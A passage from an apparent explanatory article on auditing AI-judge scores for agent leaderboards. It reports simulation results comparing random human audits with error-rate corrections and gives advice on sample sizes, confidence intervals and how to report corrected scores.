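In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues compared this method with a shared correction whose average error rates were known exactly. The shared correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions, and its average error for an agent reached 24.5 points. With the random audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent.

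A more detailed correction used separate error rates for 48 types of episode, defined by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. Its average error was 18.8 points with 600 labels, because most types had too few labels, and still 7.7 points with 4,800. Checking a random 12% of the episodes kept the error at about 2 points.

Reviewers can sample uncertain episodes more often, as long as they record each episode's probability of selection. Under the paper's rule, an episode with a 50% chance of being correct would be about five times as likely to get a human check as one with a 99% chance. In the simulation, sampling all episodes equally gave a variance only 7.7% above the ideal plan's, so the simpler method is usually good enough.

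Deciding on the sample size in advance is also important. When the researchers recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every episode, it contained the true value at every point in only 53.5% of simulated runs. They offer a wider interval that allows for repeated checks and stopping early.

The results don't yet include a test with live judges and real agents. The larger practical problem is that every new agent needs its own labels. Removing the bias also doesn't make a small audit precise. With the error rates from the 100-episode example, checking 60 of an agent's 500 episodes would leave a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is too large to separate agents A and B, whose true rates differ by 4 points. People running a leaderboard could reasonably reserve labels for the few agents whose order matters most.

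### Publishing the correction

A leaderboard entry for the agent in the 100-episode example could read: "Original score 40%, corrected score 44% (95% interval 37% to 51%). Three of 20 sampled passes and five of 30 sampled failures were wrong." The entry should link to the rules the reviewers followed and to their label for each episode, so others can dispute particular decisions.

Fiedler adds that a report should state the correction method, whether the grader's error rates are the same across agents, and the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each agent. If J is low, or clearly differs between agents, the report should make a weaker claim instead of using the correction that gives the most favourable result.

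After an audit, the builder will usually want to repair the grader as well. The repaired version needs to be audited on a fresh sample, because the episodes whose errors guided the repair will make it look more accurate than it is.
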